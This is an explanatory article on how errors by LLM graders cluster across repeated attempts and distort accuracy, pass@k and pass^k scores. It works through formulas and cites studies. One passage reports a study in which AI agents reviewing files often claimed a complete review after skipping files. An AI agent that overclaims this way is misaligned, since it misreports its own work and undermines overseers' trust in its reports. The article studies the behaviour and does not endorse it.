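# Correlated grading errors in LLM graders and their effect on repeated-attempt accuracy scores

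## Graders, repeated attempts and the scores built on them

Developers and independent evaluators test large language models (LLMs) mainly by asking them questions and grading the answers. People or simple programs used to do the grading. Now another LLM often does it, because free-form answers are too varied for a simple program to match and too numerous for people to read. Evaluators also tend to have the tested model answer each question several times, then use the grades to work out how often it succeeds, whether it succeeds at least once, or whether it succeeds every time. A model's answers to the same question usually resemble one another, so a grader that misgrades one may well misgrade the similar ones too. These errors do not average out as independent errors would. Measuring their effect on the scores requires some terms from machine-learning evaluation and survey statistics.

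### What a grader does

A *grader* marks an answer right or wrong. A *rule-based checker* is a program that grades by fixed rules, typically by running submitted code against unit tests (small tests with known correct outputs). An *LLM grader* is a language model that judges the answer. An *attempt* is one answer sampled from the tested model for one question, and the *reference answer* is the answer key for that question.

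*Eigen-Agent* (2025), a paper on scientific question answering, reprints the standard grading prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The grader receives the question, the response and the correct answer. It copies out the final answer from the response (or writes "None"), explains whether that answer differs from the correct one, and ends with "yes" or "no". The prompt allows a small margin of error on numerical problems and counts any ambiguity as a "no". It also instructs the grader not to solve the problem itself, so the grader should judge only by the correct answer it was given.

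Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works in much the same way. According to UK AISI's documentation page *Model Grading*, the grader sees a question, a criterion and a submission, and ends its response with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The criterion can be a bare answer or a sentence such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." When the software can't find a grade in the response, it leaves that item out of the count, as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains. One correct answer, one incorrect answer and one unreadable verdict therefore give an accuracy of one half rather than one third.

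A grader can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer graded as correct, and a *false rejection* is a correct answer graded as wrong. Suppose a question asks for a speed and the reference answer is 12.5 metres per second. Accepting 12.5 kilometres per hour would be a false acceptance. Rejecting 45 kilometres per hour, which is the same speed as the reference, would be a false rejection.

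*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) defines the false acceptance rate as the probability of a positive grade given that the answer is wrong, and the false rejection rate as the probability of a negative grade given that it is right. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts are correct. A grader that rejects 3 of those 60 and accepts 4 of the 40 wrong ones has a false rejection rate of 5%, a false acceptance rate of 10% and an overall error rate of 7%. With the same two rates, the overall error rate would be higher on a harder set of questions, because more of the answers would be wrong.

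Rule-based checkers also make both errors. The benchmark τ-bench has an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) handle customer-service requests, and a program then compares the final state of the database with the state it should be in. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *τ-bench* that passing this check might not mean the agent succeeded. An agent can issue the right refund without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require, and the program will still pass the attempt.

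### Why evaluators sample several attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A single attempt gives only one right or wrong result per question, which is a very noisy estimate of the model's chance of success. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) add in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that lowering the randomness does not eliminate this variation. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next word, floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can change the output. For agents, the environment may also vary. Evaluators therefore run each question several times and average the results.

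Evaluators also give models repeated attempts because retries are of interest in themselves. A programmer with a good set of tests can have a model write twenty versions of a function, throw away those that fail and keep one that passes. The programmer needs only one version to work. A customer asking an airline's agent for a refund gets one conversation, and the airline wants every such conversation to go well. *Best-of-n* formalizes the programmer's method by sampling n answers and submitting one that the grader accepts or scores highest. The grader then both selects the answer and marks it.

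### Average accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

*Average accuracy* is the share of a question's attempts that the grader marks correct, averaged over questions. If the grader marks c of a question's n attempts correct, that question's share is c/n. Average accuracy estimates *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. The obvious way to measure it is to draw exactly k attempts per question and report the fraction of questions with a success among them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, noted that this can have high variance, and drew a larger number n of attempts instead. From these they computed, for each question,

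pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups containing no correct attempt. Their ratio is the share of groups that fail entirely, and one minus the ratio is the share with at least one success.

For example, a question might have n = 10 attempts, of which c = 3 are correct and 7 are wrong. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

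If the attempts are independent and n is at least k, the counting formula is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true pass@k over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives a biased estimate. For an observed rate of 0.3 and five attempts, this shortcut gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 0.832. The observed rate varies around the true one, and because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, this variation makes the estimate too low on average.

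*Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at a question are correct. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work where reliability matters more than an occasional success. Its estimator uses the same kind of counting, C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups made up wholly of correct attempts. For the question above the two scores move apart quickly:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
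| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

At k = 1 both scores equal c/n. The zeros and the one need careful interpretation. With only seven wrong attempts, any group of eight must contain a correct one, so the estimate is exactly 1, but a model with a true success rate of 0.3 would still fail all eight attempts about 6% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the same warning about c = 0, where pass@k is zero for every k although the true probability may be above zero.

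Pass@k and pass^k have to be calculated for each question before they are averaged over questions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, one that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. Pass@2 is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so the benchmark's pass@2 is 0.5, and so is its pass^2. Pooling the attempts into a success rate of 0.5 and then applying the formulas for independent attempts would give 0.75 and 0.25, which would wrongly suggest that retries help.

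Benchmarks now often publish all three scores together. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs each of 300 agent tasks three times and grades the runs with a mixture of fixed checks and LLM graders. It reports the average score, pass@3 as a "capability ceiling" and pass^3 as a "reliability floor". Since n and k are both 3 there, pass@3 is just the fraction of tasks passed at least once.

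In these formulas, c is the number of attempts the grader accepted, because the number of correct attempts isn't observed directly. Each false acceptance therefore adds one to c, and each false rejection subtracts one. The effect of these errors differs a good deal from score to score.

### Intraclass correlation and the effective number of grades

If grading errors were independent, they would average out over many grades. *Clustered errors* occur together within a group, such as all the attempts at one question. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly two errors from the same group are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

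Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, and it grades two wrong attempts at the same question. If its errors are uncorrelated, the chance that it accepts the second attempt is still 20% after it has accepted the first. If the correlation ρ is 0.53, that chance rises to 0.2 + 0.53 × 0.8, or about 62%. It rises because the grader is more likely to accept wrong answers on some questions than on others, and one false acceptance suggests that the question is one of them.

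Formally, ρ is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if the chance of an error is the same in every group. It is 1 if the grader always errs in some groups and never in the rest, because all the variance is then between groups.

The cost of clustering follows from the variance of an average. Let each grade have variance σ², and let every pair in the group have correlation ρ. The sum of k grades then has variance kσ² from the grades themselves plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

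(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The term σ²/k is the variance that the mean of k grades would have if the grades were independent. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Survey statisticians use it when, for example, they interview several people from each household. Dividing k by the design effect gives the *effective number of grades*, the number of independent grades that would provide as much information as the k correlated ones.

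For 8 grades with a correlation of ρ = 0.53, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so the effective number of independent grades is 8 / 4.71, or about 1.7. A standard error computed as if all 8 were independent is too small by a factor of √4.71, or nearly 2.2. Collecting more grades from the same group hardly helps, because the effective number can only approach 1/ρ, here about 1.89. With 80 grades it would be 1.87.

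The effective number describes the precision of a mean, not its bias. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, the expected average accuracy on a set of wrong answers is 20% instead of 0%, whether or not the grader's errors cluster. The effective number also doesn't apply directly to pass@k and pass^k, which depend on the best and worst of k grades, respectively.

The correlation can describe either the tested agent's results or the grader's errors. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the intraclass correlation for the agent's successes and failures. A high value there is mostly good, because it means that the agent behaves consistently and that the questions differ in difficulty. A high value for grading errors means that the grader tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts at the same question. The two are easy to confuse, since even a perfect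 grader's verdicts on a question will agree whenever the attempts are all right or all wrong. Separating the grader's errors from the tested model's consistency requires comparing the verdicts with trusted labels. Zhang and Martinez do this by computing the correlation separately among correct and incorrect responses.

### Three correlations that share a formula

The same formula serves for three situations, and k counts something different in each.

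**Repeated grades of one answer.** An evaluator might give the grader the same text, "12.5 kilometres per hour", ten times. Here k is the number of times the grader marks the text, and any differences between the grades come from the grader's randomness. The benchmark *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which one model scores each finished research report five times. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes agreement across such repeats as a measure of decoding noise, the randomness in the grader's word selection. Consistent grades can still be wrong, since the grader may make the same mistake every time.

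**Grades of different answers to one question.** The tested model makes k attempts at a question, and the grader marks each one once. Here k is eight, and five of the attempts give 12.5 kilometres per hour in slightly different words. These are *near-duplicate answers*, which differ only slightly in wording, format or content, whether or not the difference changes correctness. Correlation between grading errors on different answers most directly affects average accuracy, pass@k and pass^k, because all three normally use one grade for each of several attempts. Researchers who validate graders often design their studies to account for this correlation. Zhang and Martinez take at most one response per question, reasoning that two would not be independent, while Zhu keeps several and computes error margins by resampling whole questions.

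**Different graders marking one answer.** A *panel* is a group of k graders that mark the same answer and vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) writes each grader's record as a string of zeros and ones, with a one wherever the grader disagrees with the human majority. He then averages the correlations between every pair of strings and puts that average into the formula above to get an effective number of votes. This number can be low even if the graders come from different companies, because the correlation depends only on whether they fail on the same items.

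A figure for one of these correlations cannot be used for another, though the first two are related. Grades of different answers to the same question share the question, the reference answer and the grader. Repeated grades of one answer also share its exact wording. So among wrong answers, or among right ones, the correlation between repeated grades of one answer should generally be at least as high as the correlation across answers to the same question. The first is therefore an upper limit on the second, though it may be much higher. A grader whose mistakes depend on small details of phrasing could give any single text the same grade every time and still make almost independent errors across eight attempts.

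## Three meanings of consistency in a grader

People call a grader consistent for at least three reasons. *Repeatability* means the grader returns the same verdict when it receives the same input again. *Invariance* means it gives equivalent answers the same verdict even if they differ in form, such as "12.5 metres per second" and "45 km/h". *Sensitivity* means the verdict changes whenever a small edit makes a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, as when "12.5 metres per second" becomes "12.5 kilometres per hour".

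Invariance and sensitivity matter more than repeatability when a grader marks several near-duplicate answers to one question, because they concern pairs of different texts, while repeatability concerns a single text. A good grader ignores differences between the answers that don't affect correctness and detects those that do, such as a different unit, sign or bracket.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to this. Swapping one word can make a right answer wrong, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it right. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM graders, makes the same distinction. Some of its tests rewrite an answer so that the correct grade reverses, and others change only the layout, phrasing or length.

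### Each property can occur without the others

Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that a grader could have any rate of invariance together with any rate of sensitivity. Toy examples show that repeatability is also independent of both. In these examples, the reference answer is "12.5 metres per second", and the grader marks three answers: that exact text, "45 km/h" (also right) and "12.5 kilometres per hour" (wrong). The grader marks all three in each run, and repeatability is how consistent its marks are from one run to the next.

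| Grader | Repeatable | Invariant | Sensitive | Correct grades out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any answer longer than 20 characters | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Tosses a coin before each run, then accepts everything or nothing | no | yes | no | 2 or 1 |
| Looks for the exact reference text, but tosses a coin before each run to decide whether a match counts as right or wrong | no | no | yes | 2 or 1 |
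| Accepts everything | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Accepts only the exact reference text | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Works out the right grade, then reports the opposite | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Nobody would build the coin-tossing graders, but graders similar to the one that accepts everything and the one that requires exact text are used in practice. Those two get the same number of grades right in this example, but the accept-everything grader makes a false acceptance and the exact-text grader makes a false rejection. The grader that reports the opposite of the correct grade has all three properties and is wrong every time.

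A perfectly accurate grader would have all three properties, so a grader that lacks any of them shows evidence of error. A grader can have all three and still be inaccurate, so establishing its accuracy requires some outside check on correctness.

### Repeatability: 774 agent runs and 29 close comparisons

Repeatability is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires no trusted labels or edited answers. Two studies of LLM graders got quite different results.

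In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, and checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had missed at least one file. An LLM grader, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's report with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. The grader chose one of three labels: the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or claimed a complete review.

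Smyth and colleagues had the grader label each of the 774 runs eight times from byte-identical input. All eight labels agreed in 705 runs, or 91.1%. In 43 of the other 69 runs, the labels differed on whether the agent had claimed a complete review or merely failed to mention the gap, which can be hard to tell apart when the agent writes something like "I evaluated the 210 packets". The study's main result hardly depended on which of the eight labels the researchers used. The share of misleading reports among incomplete runs was 80.4% with single labels and averaged 81.1% when the researchers resampled from the eight.

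*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found far less stability. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two answers to a question and picked the better one or declared a tie. They did this 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question, which Yagubyan calls the flip rate. A minority of questions accounted for much of the instability. Each grader had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, but the median across questions was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other.

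The two headline numbers use different measures, and unanimity over eight labels is a demanding one. They are easier to compare as the chance that a single verdict departs from the majority. That was about 2.3% for Smyth and colleagues, against Yagubyan's 13.6%, so the gap is roughly sixfold. Several differences in design probably contribute to it:

- **The question put to the grader.** Smyth and colleagues' grader had the facts about file coverage in front of it and had to match a report against them. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, and the graders' own scores for them averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Where neither answer is clearly better, there is little to hold a verdict in place.
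- **What stayed fixed.** Yagubyan randomized which answer came first. Some flips may therefore reflect a preference for the first or second position rather than randomness in the grader, so the 13.6% isn't a pure measure of repeatability. The eight inputs in the other study were identical.
- **The grader and its settings.** Claude Opus 4.8 is a much larger and newer model than either of Yagubyan's, and it ran at high reasoning effort.

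Neither study varied these one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. Yagubyan did find that setting the temperature to 0 lowered the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to floating-point and batching effects, though changes in the order of the answers could also explain some of them if the order still varied.

Yagubyan's graders also scored each answer separately, 50 times. The intraclass correlation of those scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Here, it measures the share of variance that comes from differences between answers rather than from regrading. These values seem low partly because the answers were nearly equal in quality, which left little variance between them. The same amount of noise would produce a higher correlation on answers of mixed quality.

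A grader's repeatability depends on the task and the prompt. When Yagubyan tested a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeatability of 91% in one evaluation is therefore weak evidence of how repeatable the grader will be in another.

### Invariance: one result, two layouts, opposite verdicts

Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, give an example of a grader that lacks invariance. They tested LAMBDA, an AI agent that writes and runs code to analyse data, on 153 questions with numerical answers. A rule-based checker first split the output into blocks and chose the block that shared the most keywords with the question. It accepted the answer if the number in that block closest to the reference was within 2% of it. If the checker rejected an answer, an LLM grader (GPT-4o-mini) read the full output and decided whether the agent's final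 answer was within 3% of the reference.

One question asked for the probability that a randomly chosen loan belonged to someone who had a mortgage or owned their home. The reference answer was 0.61. LAMBDA filtered the data correctly, computed 0.61 and printed it in a plain sentence. It also printed the first five rows of a table with 55 columns, and this extra output caused the checker to select the block with LAMBDA's code, which contained an instruction to round the probability to 2 decimal places. The checker took the 2 as the answer, compared it with 0.61 and rejected it.

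In another run, LAMBDA did the same computation, but the output had a slightly different layout. This time the checker selected the block with the printed result, found 0.61 and accepted it. The answer was equally correct in both runs. The checker had failed on the first run's layout, but the LLM grader read that run's whole output and found 0.61.

The checker in this case is repeatable. It has no random step, so it would reject the first output and accept the second on every run. Regrading would not have revealed the problem, which Zheng and Hsu found by comparing the grades with human labels. Of 72 answers that a person judged correct, the checker accepted 62. An earlier version that took the last number in the output accepted 19. Adding the LLM grader brought the total to 70. None of these versions accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, so all the observed errors were false rejections.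 One person did all the labelling and could see the automatic grades during a first pass, which may have made the graders look slightly better than they were.

LLM graders, like programs, can change their verdicts after edits that shouldn't affect them. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM graders on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows. When they made such harmless edits to the claims, the verdict changed for 2.9% of edits to formatting, 5.3% of changes between formal and informal wording and 8.4% of reorderings. These rates are low partly because the researchers converted each grader's scores into verdicts using a cut-off chosen so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits.

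Their study also shows that it can be hard to judge whether two versions of a claim are equivalent. Three annotators checked whether each edit preserved the claim's meaning. They agreed almost completely about changes to formatting and word order, but not about edits that made a sentence longer. Some of the added phrases, such as "as is often observed", asserted something new, and the annotators couldn't agree on whether naming a thing more precisely changes the claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues dropped the longer versions from the test. An evaluator who measures invariance with careless paraphrases that change a claim's meaning may count a grader's correct responses to those changes as failures.

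### Sensitivity: planting errors in a finished project

A grader can be perfectly invariant by ignoring the answer altogether, so a test of invariance has to be paired with a test of sensitivity. One such test is to damage good work in a known way and see whether the grade falls.

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, did this with a complete data science project, consisting of code, data processing and a short paper about earthquakes. The project ran without errors and scored well. Alexander made seven copies, each with one planted error, and had seven LLM graders mark every copy three times against a rubric with 26 items. The graders saw all the files and a record of what happened when the code ran. The average marks, in per cent, were as follows for three of the graders and for all seven together:

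| Version of the project | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Haiku 4.5 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
| Random numbers passed off as downloaded data | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Adjustment for latitude missing from the model, though the paper still describes it | 77 | 77 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 82 | 87 | 100 | 92 |
| Test script that checks nothing | 80 | 88 | 100 | 92 |
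| Wrong source named for the data | 83 | 90 | 100 | 93 |
| Causal claim, but a model that only estimates an association | 85 | 86 | 100 | 93 |
| Broken reference to a table | 84 | 93 | 100 | 95 |

Only the invented data made a large difference to the average. Six of the seven graders gave that copy 0. The grading instructions explicitly list invented data as one of four faults that reduce the whole mark to 0, but they have no such rule for the other six errors.

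Some of the small reductions are reasonable. Tests are worth 4 of the rubric's 108 points, so a useless test script should lower the score by just under 4 percentage points, and the average fell by 3. A broken table reference affects an item worth one point. The small reduction for the wrong headline result is harder to justify. The error misstates what the project found, and the rubric gives 10 points to the results and 4 to the abstract, yet the average fell by only 3 points, and Opus 5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash took off nothing. The graders differed more over the missing latitude adjustment, for which GPT-6 Sol took off 15 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took off none.

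Changes of a few points are also hard to tell from noise. When Alexander had graders mark other submissions three times, the marks differed by almost 4 points on average. Opus 5.5 gave the copy with the unsupported causal claim a higher mark than the original. Because the test used one project and three gradings per copy, it is more useful for detecting that a grader missed an error entirely than for ranking the graders.

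Haiku 4.5 missed all seven. It gave full marks to every copy, including the one with invented data, in all three gradings. On this project it behaved like the toy grader that accepts everything, with perfect repeatability and no sensitivity. It was less lenient elsewhere and gave several other projects 0. Gemini 3.8 Flash shows a milder form of the same pattern. It repeated its mark exactly on a third of the final submissions it graded, more than any other grader, which Alexander attributes to so many of its marks already being at the maximum.

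Chen, Chen and colleagues measured sensitivity on a larger scale by editing scientific claims to go further than their evidence. Human annotators confirmed that each edit did so. On average, the graders' verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of these harmful ones. Extending a claim to a new domain changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, and removing a hedge such as "may" changed it 21.0% of the time. A wrong unit in a numerical answer should be easier to catch than these subtle changes when the grader has a reference answer. Still, even obvious damage can have little effect on a score. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) found that adding a surplus bracket to between 10% and 60% of a model's programs changed the pass@32 from an LLM grader by at most 0.24 percentage points.

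### "The grader agrees with itself, so its grades can be trusted"

This argument is tempting because regrading is so cheap. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer again.
2. So little of its error on that answer is random.
3. So its verdict on that answer is probably right.
4. So its verdicts on similar answers are probably right as well.

An evaluator can measure whether a grader repeats its verdicts. Smyth and colleagues' grader mostly did, and Yagubyan's often didn't on close comparisons. If a grader repeats its verdicts, little of its error is random, at least for the prompt and settings that the evaluator tested.

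The argument fails when it moves from "not random" to "probably right". Suppose the grader accepts a particular answer with probability p each time it sees it. Two independent gradings then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.98, the rate of agreement is about 0.96. The grader is correct 98% of the time if the answer is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong, but the rate of agreement is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. No number of repeats can distinguish the two cases, since repeats only improve the estimate of p.

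Some real graders combine high agreement with low accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small LLM graders score each of 300 answers three times, on a scale out of 100, and compared the scores with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. LLaMA-3-8B was more repeatable but less accurate, scoring the answers 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed closely, so disagreement among them can't explain much of the gap.

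A grader this stable may be responding to something in the answers other than correctness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of LLM graders, reports that high agreement between repeated gradings often hides a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. It is plausible that modern graders are usually right, and that a verdict that stays the same across repeated gradings is more likely to be right than one that changes. But the evidence that graders are usually right has to come from comparing their grades with trusted labels.

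The last step, from one answer to similar ones, requires a grader to keep its verdict when irrelevant details change (invariance) and to change it when relevant ones do (sensitivity). Regrading the same answer tests neither. Zheng and Hsu's checker would have given the same verdict on 0.61 every time, yet it reversed that verdict when the layout changed. Haiku 4.5 consistently gave the sound project full marks, but it also gave full marks to the copy with invented data, which was badly wrong.

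### What repeatability does provide

Low repeatability proves that a grader makes errors, even when the right answers are unknown, because if two gradings of the same answer disagree, at least one is wrong. So if 10% of repeated pairs disagree, at least 5% of the grades are wrong. For Smyth and colleagues' grader, the correct label for a run can't appear more often than that run's most common label, so at least about 2.3% of the grader's labels on those 774 runs should be wrong. Repeatability sets a minimum for the error rate but no maximum.

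High repeatability also makes scores easier to compare. If a model's score rises after an update and the grader is repeatable, the rise is unlikely to come from the grader's randomness. By contrast, in Alexander's study, projects went through two rounds of revision, and 51% of the score changes after the second revision were smaller than the differences between repeated gradings of the same submission. An evaluator who saw only one such change couldn't have told whether the project had improved.

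Repeatability also has practical benefits. Another team can rerun the grading of saved answers and get nearly the same result. One grade per answer is usually enough, because averaging repeated grades removes only randomness, and a repeatable grader has little of it. Its mistakes are easier to investigate too. Zheng and Hsu could trace the rejection of 0.61 to a 2 in a rounding instruction because the checker made the same mistake each time it saw that output. A grader that rejected the output only occasionally would have been right more often but harder to debug.

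## Why wrong grades repeat across similar answers

The usual explanation for clustered errors is a short argument:

1. One model's attempts at a question resemble each other.
2. A grader tends to give similar answers the same grade.
3. Whether that grade is wrong depends largely on features the attempts share, such as their format or the wrong answer they arrive at.
4. So if the grader misgrades one attempt, it will probably misgrade others too.

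For example, eight attempts might all give 12.5 kilometres per hour when the correct answer is 12.5 in a different unit. A grader that compares the numbers and overlooks the units would wrongly accept all eight. The errors cluster less when the attempts give more varied answers or the grader is less consistent in its mistakes.

### How often attempts repeat a wrong answer

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had open-weight models answer 1,171 questions eight times each. For every question with at least two wrong attempts, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, give the same final answer:

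C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong attempts and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If five of eight wrong attempts say 12.5 kilometres per hour and the other three all differ, C is 20/56, or about 0.36.

On the competition problems of MATH-500, C averaged 0.51 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 0.38 with it off. On the harder AIME problems, it averaged 0.26 with reasoning and 0.14 without. C was highest on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, where there are only three wrong options, at 0.77 with reasoning and 0.65 without. In all ten comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, wrong answers agreed more with reasoning on, even though there were fewer of them. The estimates for single benchmarks are noisy.

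Whole responses are also similar, even when the prompt has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documented this repetition using 50 responses per prompt from each model. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model and 0.750 between two from different models.

In the extreme case, a model's attempts at a question are all wrong and all mean the same thing. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and tests for it with 15 random samples plus the model's default answer. Grading more attempts at such a question mostly means grading the same answer again.

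### How often similar answers get the same grade

Two attempts with identical text should get the same grade unless the grader is random. The earlier repeatability studies showed that randomness varies widely among graders. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts on identical input, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%.

Attempts that differ slightly are more common, but the evidence on them is thinner. Chen, Chen and colleagues made harmless edits to scientific claims and found that about 95% of verdicts stayed the same, which supports the premise that similar answers get the same grade. However, *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the grading request without changing its meaning made 25 LLM graders less consistent on all four tasks tested. An evaluator normally keeps the request fixed, so this effect doesn't directly cause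 similar answers to get different grades, but a grader that is sensitive to the wording of its instructions may also be sensitive to the wording of an answer.

Related evidence comes from models that answer questions rather than grade them. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the documents behind each mortgage question. When a model got one version wrong, it was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get the other wrong, depending on the model. Some of that increase may reflect hard questions, which models would often get wrong in both versions.

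A simple model shows how these two premises combine. Let r be the correlation between grading errors on two attempts that give the same wrong answer, and let s be the correlation if they give different wrong answers to the same question. If common wrong answers fool the grader about as often as rare ones, the correlation over all pairs of wrong attempts is

ρ = C × r + (1 − C) × s.

A grader with the illustrative values r = 0.9 and s = 0.1 would have ρ = 0.51 on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on, where C = 0.51. Eight grades of wrong attempts would then be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. On AIME with the mode off, where C = 0.14, the same grader would have ρ = 0.21, and eight grades would be equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones. A correlation measured on one benchmark and one tested model therefore may not carry over to another.

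### Features that misgraded answers share

A string-matching checker can reject "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5". If the tested model tends to write fractions, it may answer "1/2" in all eight attempts and be marked wrong each time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors in model training. One of those studies rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four configurations of common rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The same study found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, so it would accept 12,001 for 12,000 every time.

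LLM graders also have weaknesses of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report average false acceptance rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o when the response was a single symbol or a stock phrase that normally opens a chain of reasoning, with no answer after it.

**Writing style.** For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote correct answers in informal English, in non-native phrasing or with grammatical errors, and had two LLM graders score them out of 10. Informal essays lost 1.90 points from Llama 3.3 70B and 1.20 from Qwen 2.5 72B, even though the prompt told the graders to ignore style. Llama's penalty varied little across the 20 essays, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, as implied by the reported effect size. There was almost no penalty in maths and programming.

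A grader's penalty for style clusters wrong grades by question when it applies to some questions and not others, as it would on a benchmark that mixed essays with algebra. If a model writes informally throughout and the grader marks it down on every question, the grades are biased but not clustered.

A capable model may repeatedly reach the same plausible wrong answer by similar reasoning. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had LLM graders mark solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned coherently from it. Such answers can fool many graders at once. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled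 at least six of eight graders. A reference answer should help a good deal, because the grader can compare final answers instead of following the argument.

**A reference answer or test can be wrong.** Even a grader that compares answers perfectly will then falsely reject every correct attempt and falsely accept every attempt that repeats the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), every person who ran several of the GPQA questions got the same wrong majority answers, even with different prompts and settings. A minority of the GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of those "wrong" answers may have been right.

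The best-documented recent case involves test suites, which are rule-based. SWE-Bench Pro asks models to add features to real software projects and runs hidden tests on the result. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and five software engineers separately examined each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

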